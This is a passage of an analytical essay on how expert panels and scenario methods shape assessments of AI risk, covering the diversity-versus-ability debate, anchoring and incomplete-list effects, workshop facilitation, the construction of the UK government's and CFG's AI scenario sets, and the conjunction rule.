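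In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both the theorem and the simulation. She pointed out that the theorem as stated was false because it lacked a condition about ties, and argued that the corrected version was trivial. Suppose there are six kinds of solver, and an organiser can make unlimited copies of each. Fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six kinds, which together always find the best solution. But the fifty best out of 10,000 picks will almost certainly be copies of the same solver, and by assumption these do no better than one. The random group wins because it contains every kind of solver. Real candidates don't come in identical copies, so the result is little help in deciding whom to hire.

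Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness rather than diversity. Groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than typical random groups.

Defenders answered some of these objections. According to Grim and colleagues, Page showed in 2015 that the missing condition was easy to add, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that the other objections did little to undermine how political theorists used the result. Grim and colleagues also answered the objection about randomness. The original measure of diversity compares solvers' steps position by position, so it counts two solvers as diverse if they have the same three steps in a different order. When Grim and colleagues instead built groups to include as many different steps as possible, those groups clearly beat random ones.

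But they also found a more serious limit, which is that on a random ring, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. On smoother rings, where neighbouring points had similar heights, skill carried over between problems and groups of the best solvers gained a small advantage. Small groups also favoured the best solvers, while a wider range of possible steps favoured random groups.

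Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the Hong-Page proof but say that it can't guide a choice between real candidates. They also found that in nearly half of cases, a random group in the simulation had all twelve step lengths and could try everything. No workshop can consider every possible harm from AI. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions and derives the opposite theorem, that ability beats diversity.

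The critics are right that the theorem can't settle who should attend a workshop. The simulation also differs from a workshop because its solvers can see at once whether a new point is higher, while participants can't see whether a suggested threat is real. But the example of the nurse doesn't depend on the theorem. When the task is to list many threats, a person who notices different things is valuable even if others notice more. To judge whether a scenario could happen, however, the panel needs someone who knows how the technology works.

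### Who gets an invitation?

Organisers usually start with people they know. Fröhling and colleagues found the first two of their seven specialists through a mailing list at their own organisation, and those two referred them to others outside it. This is a quick way to find willing experts, but people tend to recommend colleagues who share their interests. Organisers could at least publish how they found each participant and who declined.

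Threats also depend on local law and custom, so a mostly British panel like University College London's may misjudge them in other countries. A Death App, for example, would raise different problems where assisted dying is legal than where it is a crime.

Inviting people of more nationalities won't necessarily bring in more ways of thinking. According to *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, people use "diversity" to mean several things and draw unjustified conclusions when they confuse them. Ten computer scientists from ten countries may have read the same papers. A nurse and a programmer may notice quite different dangers even if they come from the same town.

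A participant's profession affects their judgement as well as their knowledge. In studies where medical panels rated the uses of a procedure, doctors who perform it generally approved more of those uses than doctors from other specialties, even with the same evidence. This doesn't show who is right, because surgeons know more about what an operation can achieve but also earn their living from it.

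The same ambiguity applies to AI companies. Meta's staff know its models better than outsiders do, but a threat they add to the company's framework could delay a product. Other sponsors, such as a security agency or a charity that works on a particular danger, may instead want experts to confirm that the danger is important. Readers can't tell from a list of threats whether such interests affected it. Organisers could make this easier to check by asking each participant to list threats privately before the discussion and publishing the totals by type of employer.

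### Are AI safety panels too narrow?

Critics of AI safety gatherings reasonably object that the choice of participants can skew the results. People who work with victims of abuse might have raised the sexual imagery that the 2017 Oxford workshop's report left out. A panel drawn only from AI safety will probably miss some concerns of AI ethics researchers. Specialists may also overrate the dangers they study every day. AI experts and generalist forecasters have given very different probabilities for an AI catastrophe.

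But a broader panel can miss things that technical specialists would notice. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans scenarios, based on real incidents, in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. The participants named a wide range of risks and readily recognised failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but they often missed failures that began earlier, such as a developer's improper collection of data. Asking more members of the public would probably not fill this gap, because few of them see how a company builds a model.

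Judging some threats also takes knowledge that very few people have. To tell whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a panel needs someone who knows which laboratory steps are hard. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that individual ability tends to matter more than diversity when groups solve difficult technical problems, but less when they estimate quantities. Even a fairly narrow panel can do well within its field. The Oxford participants' report, for example, anticipated fraud by fake video call.

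An organiser can choose a different panel for each threat. A risk scenario is a chain of events, so the organiser can invite someone who understands each event. For a biological weapon, the panel needs a virologist, a person who tests AI models and someone who knows how laboratories buy their materials. For blackmail with fake sexual images, it needs a police investigator, a child-protection worker and an engineer who understands image generators. The virologist and the child-protection worker would each add little to the other's panel.

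## How far do briefings and examples steer a panel?

Before asking for ideas, organisers usually give a panel something to read or watch, such as University College London's opening slides or the Ottawa background paper. Its numbers, examples and omissions can all steer the panel. Recent news also steers people, whatever is in the briefing.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on later answers. If the hospital panel's briefing paper mentions a forecast that 20% of hospitals will suffer AI-assisted fraud, members will probably give estimates closer to 20% than they otherwise would. Examples can have a similar effect on ideas, which design researchers call fixation. After reading about the gang that clones a consultant's voice to order opioids, members may suggest cloned voices that ask for patient records, wages and door codes.

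People also neglect what a list omits. If the voting form lists fraud, ransomware, data leaks and "other", members may give little thought to nurses who have stopped checking the dosing software. Salience, the ease with which something comes to mind, may also affect rankings. If newspapers reported last week that a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, the panel may rank bad advice first even though the briefing never mentions it.

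### Eleven teams and two lists

Zhou and colleagues tested two briefings on the risks of a companion chatbot. They recruited 40 young people, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, who often used chatbots, and formed eleven teams of three or four. Each team read a short risk report and then used the Futures Wheel to work out consequences at three levels. Five teams, chosen at random, read risks that AI practitioners had named. The other six read an equally long list from language models role-playing the chatbot's stakeholders.

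The practitioners' list was a sample from the 244 risks that 45 people had named in the eight workshops on the same kind of chatbot. Those workshops began without a list, but according to *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, the organisers asked for risks that a team of developers could realistically address and showed participants the judging criteria. An instruction like this discourages people from naming harms that no developer can fix, so the list reflects the task as well as the practitioners. It may also reflect help from AI, because some workshops in the series had an AI assistant, apparently including at least two of these eight.

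| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list (5 teams) | Simulated stakeholders' list (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| All risks | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order consequences | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| *Selected categories* | | |
| Human–computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 2.4 | 5.6 |
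| System safety failures and limitations | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Later consequences accounted for the entire difference in volume. Zhou and colleagues conclude that practitioners' risks anchor people on familiar problems, while the simulated list helps them think further ahead.

A simpler explanation for part of the result is that some teams may have repeated or extended what they had just read. Each list has 20 entries. The simulated list classes ten of them as technical risks, and most of those describe the chatbot failing at its job, for example by missing signs that a user is in danger or by crashing under heavy use. The practitioners' list has only six technical entries, mostly about data breaches, privacy and bias. Teams given the simulated list then named more system failures, and teams given the practitioners' list named slightly more privacy risks. Zhou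 and colleagues don't report how many of the teams' risks were already on their lists, so readers can't tell how many were new.

Copying doesn't explain everything. The practitioners' list had entries on weak legislation, unclear accountability and barriers to new companies, which all seem to belong with socioeconomic harms. Yet the teams that read it named fewer than half as many risks in that category. The wording may have mattered. When teams are repeatedly asked what happens next, "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly" is easier to build on than "Difficulties in legislating effectively", because it already contains a person and a first consequence. If wording is the reason, an organiser could get much of the benefit of simulating people just by rewriting the practitioners' list in full sentences.

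The experiment is also very small. One team that named 12 more risks than usual would raise the average of six teams by two. Zhou and colleagues call some of the differences significant, but they report neither a significance test nor the results for each team. They studied a single product and had designed the tool that produced the more successful list. Each condition used only one list, so the experiment compares just two sets of 20 risks. Another 20 from the practitioners' 244 might have done better.

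The biggest gap is that every team received a list, so we can't tell whether the simulated list helped, the practitioners' list hindered, or both. The original workshops started without a list and produced about 5.4 risks per person (244/45), compared with about 5.1 (204/40) for the eleven teams. This similarity doesn't show that lists make no difference, because the practitioners were different people, in larger groups, with different instructions. A fair test would randomly assign a third set of teams to start without a list.

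### What people miss when a list is incomplete

Psychologists have studied incomplete lists more rigorously, though for car failures rather than AI risks. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed students a fault tree, which sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches: the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. The students estimated what percentage of failures belonged to each branch and to a seventh category, "all other problems".

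Two more groups of students saw trees with three of the six branches missing. If they had noticed the gap, they would have moved the missing causes into "other". Students with the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "other". Without the first three of these, "other" should therefore have received 46.8%, but it received 14.0%.

| Who saw an incomplete tree | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share expected from the full tree |
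|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People made this error even though the instructions included a warning that the branches "probably don't cover all possibilities". Organisers attach almost the same disclaimer to lists of AI threats. In a follow-up study, people who saw an incomplete tree also judged the car less likely to fail at all. A ministry that receives a short list of AI threats may similarly overestimate how safe its hospitals are.

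Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as the students, but the mechanics did somewhat better. Mechanics who saw the incomplete tree put "other" 15.5 percentage points higher than those who saw the full tree. It should have been 38.1 points higher, so they made 41% of the needed adjustment. Students who saw the same incomplete tree made only 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but the difference suggests that expertise helps somewhat.

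Later researchers disputed why this happens. Slovic and colleagues' explanation was "out of sight, out of mind", meaning that people don't think of causes they can't see. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, which reports five studies, proposes that people begin by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. "Other" would therefore start at 1/7 (14%) on the full tree, which has seven categories, and at 1/4 (25%) on the incomplete tree, which has four, even though on the incomplete tree it has to cover four of the original seven.

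A rough calculation suggests that equal shares explain only part of the effect. If people had split the total evenly and adjusted nothing, those four categories would have received 57% on the full tree, against 25% for "other" on the incomplete tree, a gap of 32 percentage points. The two groups of students had gaps of 33 and 38 points, even though students clearly did adjust, since those with the full tree gave the battery five times as large a share as mischief. So they probably also forgot about causes they weren't shown. The mechanics' gap of 23 points is small enough for equal shares to explain.

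The two explanations lead to different advice. If people forget causes they aren't shown, organisers should add missing threats to the list. If people start from equal shares, organisers also have to be careful about how they divide the threats already listed. Suppose a voting form offers cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation and "other", and each member divides 100 points among them. A member who starts from equal shares gives cyberattacks 25 points. If the organisers replace that entry with ransomware, espionage and sabotage, the form has six categories and the starting total for cyberattacks rises to 50, even though the member has learned nothing new about them.

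These experiments asked people to divide percentages, not to name missing causes. A mechanic asked to list every reason a car might not start would surely have mentioned the ignition. The results therefore apply more directly to votes on a prepared list of AI threats than to open brainstorming. But cars have a limited number of parts and the mechanics had repaired cars for years, whereas nobody has comparable experience of all the ways AI could cause harm.

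### Do experts resist a starting number?

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that the equal-share effect was smaller among people who knew more about the subject. Leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others, still showed it. The effect is a type of anchoring in which the form's layout supplies the starting number.

People can also anchor on their own estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. If the ranges had been well judged and the errors independent, all seven would miss about once in 128 tries (0.5⁷). The engineers' errors may have had a common cause, so the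 true odds were probably less extreme. One explanation, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman proposed for overly narrow ranges in general, is that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it.

Neither study gave AI experts a misleading figure, so the size of the effect in an AI workshop is unknown. An organiser could measure it with two versions of one briefing paper. Half the members would read that a forecaster puts the chance of a particular attack at 1%, and the other half would read 20%. If the two halves gave similar estimates, the organiser wouldn't need to worry about the figure. Most organisers will find it easier to collect each member's estimate before showing them anyone else's. This wouldn't prevent the kind of error the engineers made, because each member would still start from a private guess.

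### The pull of the news

Even without a briefing, panel members have read the news. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of an American civic organisation how often various causes of death occurred. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide was about as common as fatal strokes, which were about 11 times more frequent. The researchers traced many of the errors to how much people had heard about each cause and how easily they could remember or imagine it.

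Newspaper coverage showed a similar pattern. Slovic and colleagues report a count of the deaths covered by one paper in Oregon and another in Massachusetts. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many Americans as homicide did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. The number of deaths the papers reported correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates. When the researchers held the true number of deaths constant, the correlations for the two papers were 0.89 and 0.85. This doesn't prove that the papers caused the errors in people's estimates, because editors may choose stories that already interest their readers.

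The causes of death that people underestimated tended to be undramatic, to kill one person at a time and to be common in non-fatal form. An AI system that slightly miscalculates doses in many hospitals fits that description, but a driverless car that hits a crowd does not. Specialists know more than newspaper readers about their own subject, but a security engineer may know about dosing errors only from the news.

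News of recent disasters can also keep people from imagining worse ones. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study of flood plains in which managers seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. If an AI panel does the same, its scenarios will include nothing worse than the worst incident so far.

Lichtenstein and colleagues specifically instructed participants to avoid these sources of bias, but the participants were unable to do so. A facilitator who asks a panel to ignore the headlines should therefore expect little effect.

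### A blank page or a prepared list?

Zhou and colleagues argue that participants who start without a briefing or examples use up their attention on well-known risks. Their practitioners' list partly supports this, with entries such as "Possibilities of scams" that would apply to almost any online product. But a prepared list can also narrow the range of ideas, as it did for the students who looked up uses for an umbrella and then repeated one another.

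Suppose a panel has time to discuss 30 ideas. Without a briefing, it spends 20 of them on threats the organisers already knew about and has 10 left for new ones. If a briefing lists those 20 threats, the panel can use all 30 ideas to look for new ones, but some will be variations on the list. The briefing helps only if there are fewer than 20 variations. With 12, the panel finds 18 new threats, and with 24 it finds only six. Organisers rarely know whether a briefing helped, because they don't record which ideas came from it.

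The effect of a list also depends on whether people can add to it. Zhou and colleagues started some of their simulated panels with five general roles, such as developer and regulator, and others with about 30 specific ones. In simulations that had to keep to these roles, the longer list produced risks that scored clearly higher for novelty (3.12 against 2.36 on a five-point scale). When the models could add roles, the short list did as well or slightly better (3.48 against 3.42). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the detailed list may have narrowed the models' search, but the difference is too small to show this, and it reversed under another way of ranking the risks. Still, the simulations suggest that a short list loses little if participants have the time and freedom to extend it.

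One compromise is to let people start alone and offer help later. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* describes an AI assistant that at first posted ideas every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The researchers then changed it to give hints when a team asked. Teams generally wanted to develop their own ideas first, and mostly used the tool when they were stuck or short of time. Fewer than a quarter of their final ideas came directly from it.

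With this help, teams working on the companion chatbot named 96 risks, compared with 80 for teams without it. Judges considered the assisted teams' risks more plausible and more severe, but hardly more novel (1.83 against 1.80 on a three-point scale). For a more specialised system that allocates donated kidneys, the totals were 46 and 42, with no significant improvement in plausibility or severity. Late help therefore seems to add plausible risks but few novel ones. The experiment compared teams with and without the tool, so it doesn't show that late help is better than early help. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said", which suggests that help can come too late.

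The tool could also show teams real incidents, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots. Participants valued these because they made the risks concrete. But a vivid incident can dominate a discussion, just as a headline can, so organisers who use incidents should choose them from several categories of harm and include some that received little coverage.

For most workshops, the best order is probably private listing, then the briefing, then a second round of private listing. The experiments with nominal groups support private lists but did not vary the timing of a briefing. The reason to list first is that a briefing can't influence lists already handed in. Members can then use the prepared list to check for gaps, quickly cross off the obvious threats they have already written down, and spend the second round on threats that neither list contains.

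This order also shows how far the briefing moved the panel. Suppose 3 of the 12 hospital specialists list cloned voices before they read the ministry's paper, and 11 list them afterwards. The ministry would know that eight members got the idea from its paper, so it could not present their agreement as independent support for the threat.

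## How do facilitation and selection shape the final set of scenarios?

After a panel produces its ideas, someone has to run the discussion, combine the suggestions and choose a few scenarios to publish. The Government Office for Science has described this process in unusual detail. For its 2023 scenarios for AI in 2030, it narrowed 32 possible futures to five.

### From 32 futures to five

The office started with five "critical uncertainties", factors it considered important and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each, it defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 combinations. The office then tested every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts voted to select the five they judged most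 diverse and informative.

The choice of uncertainties already excludes a lot, because a risk that depends on none of them can appear only as a detail in someone's story. Using only two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty also leaves out moderate ones. Adding one moderate outcome to each would have produced 243 combinations.

A single mistaken judgement in the consistency check can remove a quarter of the possible futures before anyone votes. If the office rules out one pair of outcomes, such as unsafe AI and wide use, it loses 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could each have gone either way. Four exclusions can reduce the 32 combinations to 13. This happens, for example, if the five uncertainties are listed in a row and no two neighbours can both be high.

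Voting can also fail to produce the varied set that policymakers need, because people vote for scenarios individually. Suppose that 70 experts have five votes each, and 42 of them care mainly about security. If those 42 agree on five scenarios, each gets at least 42 votes and no other scenario can get more than 28. The other 28 experts then have no influence on a final set of five.

GO-Science also deliberately left out any largely benign future, according to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the published version of the 2023 work. It had assumed no new government policy, and most of the experts thought such policy would be needed to control the risks. One effect of these choices is that none of the five final scenarios has high global cooperation, although half of the original 32 combinations did. The five score 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for cooperation on a scale from 1 to 5, so a department could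 not use them to test a policy that depends on countries working well together. The 2026 set fills this gap with Augmented Growth, which GO-Science added to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

Haste may have contributed. GO-Science wrote the original scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and acknowledges that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives. In a companion paper on the risks of advanced AI, it thanks more than 50 experts for helping "often with unreasonable deadlines".

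### What the 2026 set leaves out

The 2026 scenarios use six uncertainties, each with a five-point scale. That allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which the office developed five. It doesn't say how likely each one is, so readers can't tell whether it considers Take-Off, the scenario with misaligned and highly capable AI, a serious prospect.

The Government Office for Science lists several limitations of its scenarios. Their uncertainties do not focus explicitly on social effects such as loneliness and inequality. Shortages of energy and computing power could constrain AI in more futures than the scenarios suggest, and public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption. The office also generally assumed that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, although it accepts that laws, costs or habits could keep adoption low.

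The 2023 set included such a future, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. The office replaced it in 2026, and adoption is now fairly high or very high in all three futures where AI becomes highly capable. The current set therefore no longer covers a possibility that the office itself names.

Users can narrow the set further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it treated highly capable AI as a given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department reasoned that its main question was how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. This is a sensible way to focus a study, but the department can't use the remaining scenarios to test what happens if it reorganises hospitals around AI and progress then slows.

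### Three ways to build a set

The simplest common method is the two-by-two matrix. Participants list the forces that could shape the future, group the related ones, and rank the groups by importance and uncertainty. They choose two, such as the speed of AI progress and public access to the best models, and cross the extremes to make four boxes. Four subgroups then each write a scenario for one box. The scenarios are easy to remember, but they depend heavily on which two forces the group picks. Pairing the five uncertainties in the original UK project could have produced ten different matrices.

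Morphological analysis, which the UK office combined with workshops, handles more variables. The organisers list the possible states of each variable and check which pairs of states could not occur together. They discard every combination that contains such a pair, then choose a few contrasting futures from the rest.

In cross-impact balance, experts instead score how strongly each state encourages or discourages every state of the other variables. For any combination, the organisers add up the influences on each variable. A combination is stable if the totals favour the states it already contains. Suppose a panel considers AI progress (fast or slow), adoption (wide or narrow) and rivalry between governments (intense or mild), and gives these invented scores:

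| Influence of | On fast progress | On wide adoption | On intense rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +1 | +2 |
| Wide adoption | +1 | – | −1 |
| Intense rivalry | +2 | −2 | – |

The panel reasons that fast progress makes AI more useful and alarms other governments, wide adoption pays for research and ties economies together, and intense rivalry brings public money and secrecy. The opposite states have the opposite effects, so narrow adoption scores −1 for fast progress and +1 for intense rivalry.

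Now take a future with fast progress, wide adoption and intense rivalry. Adoption gets +1 from progress and −2 from rivalry, a total of −1, which points to narrow adoption. The combination undermines itself, so the panel discards it. With fast progress, narrow adoption and intense rivalry, the totals are:

- progress: 2 − 1 = +1, which favours fast
- adoption: 1 − 2 = −1, which favours narrow
- rivalry: 2 + 1 = +3, which favours intense

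All three match, so this future is stable. The only other stable future is the opposite, with slow progress, wide adoption and mild rivalry. Fast progress directly encourages adoption, but the secrecy that comes with rivalry outweighs that effect. A panel that checked only pairs might have rejected both futures because it would have expected fast progress to go with wide adoption.

The result is also sensitive to a single judgement. If the panel decides that rivalry has no effect on adoption, it changes one pair of opposite scores from −2 and +2 to 0, and the stable futures become one that is fast, wide and intense and one that is slow, narrow and mild. Two panels that disagreed only about this effect would therefore publish different scenarios.

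Real models are far larger. In its *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, modelled the world in 2040 with 11 variables and 45 states in total. These make 4.05 million combinations, very few of which are stable. A complete table for 45 states has roughly 1,800 scores, so the experts have to score some subjects they hardly know.

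### Can discussion find the surprising futures?

Critics of intuitive methods argue that people can't follow so many interactions in their heads, so they tend to combine outcomes that seem to belong together and miss futures that are coherent but surprising. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), a paper about scenarios for cutting carbon emissions, criticises conventional methods for limited consistency and too narrow a range of expert views. It proposes having an AI model simulate experts who agree on the variables and their interactions. Software then runs a version of cross-impact balance and adds random shocks to see which futures persist. This makes the calculations easy, but it doesn't show that the simulated experts' scores are right.

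In *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) review criticisms of the intuitive approach and defend it. They accept that the basic method long lacked a theoretical foundation and that critics have dismissed it as an art. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg described it as speculating about various futures in the hope of hitting on the right one.

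Wright and colleagues' main defence of judging scenarios by plausibility draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who argued that nobody can list every possible future, so nobody can sensibly divide 100% of the probability among them. He suggested asking instead how hard each outcome is to believe. If a panel thinks of a sixth future, its members can find it believable without finding the other five any less so. Wright and colleagues argue that this gives such judgements a formal basis, provided the people using the scenarios accept Shackle's axioms.

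They also recommend looking for several kinds of cause. One event may trigger another, laws may block an expected event, a gradual change may suddenly become a different kind of change, and powerful people may act to protect their interests. A discussion can account for a minister who changes course after a scandal more easily than a table of fixed scores can. The formal methods are better at searching many combinations, while discussion is better at explaining how one of them could come about. But Shackle's argument doesn't answer the complaint about missed futures, because a panel can judge a future's plausibility only after somebody has thought of it. Organisers who want surprising scenarios therefore have good reason to run the calculation before the discussion.

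### How the Centre for Future Generations handled 512 futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used morphological analysis for a set of AI scenarios completed in April 2025. Its staff began with 25 variables and kept nine that they considered influential and reasonably independent. They dropped job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The UK office did the opposite in 2026, turning job losses into a separate uncertainty.

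CFG defined each of the nine variables as something that either happens or doesn't, such as a binding international agreement to restrict the most powerful AI. This gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The four exclusions that CFG explains are enough to reduce these to 210, and it gives different kinds of reasons for them.

One exclusion rests on the causal claim that the United States and China would not begin an all-out AI race unless AI could greatly speed up AI research. CFG also left out futures in which powerful models are freely available but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse matter more for policy. That choice suits a document meant to prepare governments for trouble. But because CFG removed these futures in advance, a reader who counts the scenarios might conclude that open models nearly always lead to disaster.

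A third exclusion shows how easily a consistency check can rule out a possible future. CFG considered it impossible, without an international agreement, for one developer to be at least a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. That combination is impossible if the front-runner is American, but possible if it is Chinese, because the leading American developer would then be behind and therefore less than a year ahead. The rule thus removes a future that many governments would want to consider. CFG's explanation may have hidden the problem, because it describes the narrow American lead as at least a year, although CFG defines it as less than a year.

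CFG's staff then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten main stories. They wanted a number that would not overwhelm readers, and they decided through internal discussion which stories were essential. If changing one variable did not alter a story's importance for decisions, they folded that version into another scenario. About 20 outside experts saw a draft only after CFG had chosen this set, though they could still propose missing futures.

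### Structured methods and an AI assistant

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* tested facilitation more directly, in ten workshops with 54 participants. Six workshops considered a companion chatbot. Two of these used the Futures Wheel, two used empathy mapping (working out what a particular user would see, hear, think and feel), and two used free-form brainstorming on a blank canvas. One workshop in each pair had an AI assistant. The other four workshops considered the kidney allocation system and used only the two structured methods, again with and without AI.

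The researchers report that structured methods clearly outperformed free-form brainstorming. But they ran only one workshop for each combination of product, method and AI help, so an unusually imaginative team could account for some of the difference.

With the same caution, AI assistance helped much more with the chatbot than with the kidney system, and not only for the risks. Assisted chatbot teams produced 48% more benefits, risks and remedies in total. For the kidney system, the gains in quality were mostly limited to risks more specific to the product and remedies more likely to work. The researchers suggest that the assistant helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. (They put the increase in output for the kidney system at 22%, although the totals in their results table, 138 against 98, give 41%.)

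The assistant also seems to have changed how people felt about the chatbot. Assisted participants were less anxious about being responsible for it (1.8 against 2.5 on a five-point scale) and more comfortable with using or recommending it (2.7 against 2.0), possibly because their teams listed 68 benefits, compared with 29 for the unassisted teams, while the number of risks rose far less. This is a reason for organisers who want a sober list of threats to be wary of such a tool.

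In these Futures Wheel sessions, a team added a first consequence only if every member found it plausible. If each of five members has a 90% chance of accepting an ordinary idea, the team accepts it 59% of the time. If each has a 50% chance of accepting an odd idea, the team accepts it only 3% of the time. Requiring unanimity keeps out nonsense, but also threats that only one specialist understands.

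### Loud voices and appointed critics

Wright and colleagues point out that the basic intuitive method does nothing to offset differences in status, so junior participants may hesitate to say things their managers won't like. Dominant speakers also leave less time for everyone else. If one of five people talks for half of a 105-minute session, the others have about 13 minutes each. Some participants in the chatbot and kidney workshops wanted a future AI tool to moderate discussions by restraining dominant speakers and inviting quieter people to speak.

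Discussion can distort a panel's judgement even when everyone speaks equally. One such effect is group polarisation, in which a group often comes out of a discussion with a more extreme version of the view that most members already favoured. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French students who were mildly favourable to President de Gaulle became more favourable after discussing him in groups, while their mildly negative attitude to Americans became more negative. One explanation is that members mostly hear new arguments for the majority's side, much as groups with a hidden profile discuss shared facts more than private ones. A panel that leans slightly towards cyberattacks as the worst AI threat may therefore finish the day convinced of it, without any new evidence. Organisers can detect this by collecting private votes before and after the discussion.

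Another remedy is to assign people to disagree. In devil's advocacy, one subgroup makes a proposal and another attacks it. In dialectical inquiry, each subgroup develops its own proposal, and the whole group then debates the assumptions behind them. Wright and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner that compared both techniques with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Participants gave both techniques higher ratings for the quality of the outcome and for how well they exposed assumptions.

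However, these were the participants' own ratings, and people who have just had a vigorous argument may overestimate what it achieved. Wright and colleagues also warn that badly managed conflict could make it harder for a group to work together later. They recommend that once a subgroup has finished a scenario, another subgroup should criticise it. This takes little effort and gives the critics something definite to criticise. The benefit will be smaller if every subgroup comes from the same organisation, because the critics may share the scenario writers' assumptions.

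A premortem makes it easier to criticize a plan. The facilitator announces that the plan has failed and asks everyone to write down why, rather than asking whether it could fail. The facilitator might tell the hospital panel, "It is 2029, our AI safety plan was a disaster, and patients died. What happened?" Nobody has to oppose a colleague's plan, because the exercise assumes it failed.

The psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested the idea behind the premortem in 1989. They found that people gave more reasons for an event when they had to treat it as certain than when it was only possible. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less. This supports using premortems to find more threats, but it doesn't show that the extra threats are likely. A facilitator who has just told people to assume a disaster shouldn't then ask them how probable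 that disaster is.

### Who writes the final text?

After the discussion, the organisers decide which comments to combine and what the scenarios will say. Scenarios can change a lot at this stage, as the published scores of the original UK scenarios show. The 32 combinations consisted entirely of extremes, but 12 of the 25 scores in GO-Science's final table are intermediate (2, 3 or 4), and the "AI 'Wild West'" scenario is at an extreme on only one of the five uncertainties. These changes probably made the stories more believable, but they also mean that the futures in the report are not quite the combinations that passed the consistency check.

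The organisers also decide how to use experts' comments. CFG's staff collected the feedback in internal notes, grouped similar points, checked them for consistency and drew up a list of changes. The health department interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about its adapted scenarios, then refined the scenarios but kept their original logic. This meant an interviewee could correct a detail about hospital staffing but could not easily persuade the department to bring back a future in which AI progress slows.

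Agreement between published scenarios can also reflect shared advisers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the Ottawa report, both gave CFG feedback. Two other experts who gave CFG feedback, Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also advised on or reviewed the UK's 2026 scenarios. If all three reports include a race between the United States and China, readers should not count that as three independent findings.

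Organisers can widen a set of scenarios as well as narrow it. CFG at first assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict. Some reviewers suggested that governments might act more cautiously and settle into a long stand-off, and CFG published both endings. If its staff had treated this suggestion as a minor variation, the set would have had one fewer scenario, even though the experts had given the same advice.

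## Does a detailed scenario improve or distort judgement of likelihood?

Detail makes it harder for readers to judge how likely a published scenario is. The story of the gang that clones a consultant's voice is easier to imagine than "Criminals use AI to steal drugs from a hospital", and may seem more believable. But it can't be more probable, because the general statement covers every theft with a cloned voice as well as thefts that use AI in other ways.

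This is the conjunction rule: the probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. A chain of events therefore can't be more probable than its least likely link, and it is usually much less probable. The cloned-voice scenario has about six links. The gang finds a good recording, makes a convincing clone, gets through to the pharmacy at night, persuades the pharmacist, has the order released without a call back, and collects the drugs. Suppose that each step has an 80% chance if all the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole plan works is then

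0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%.

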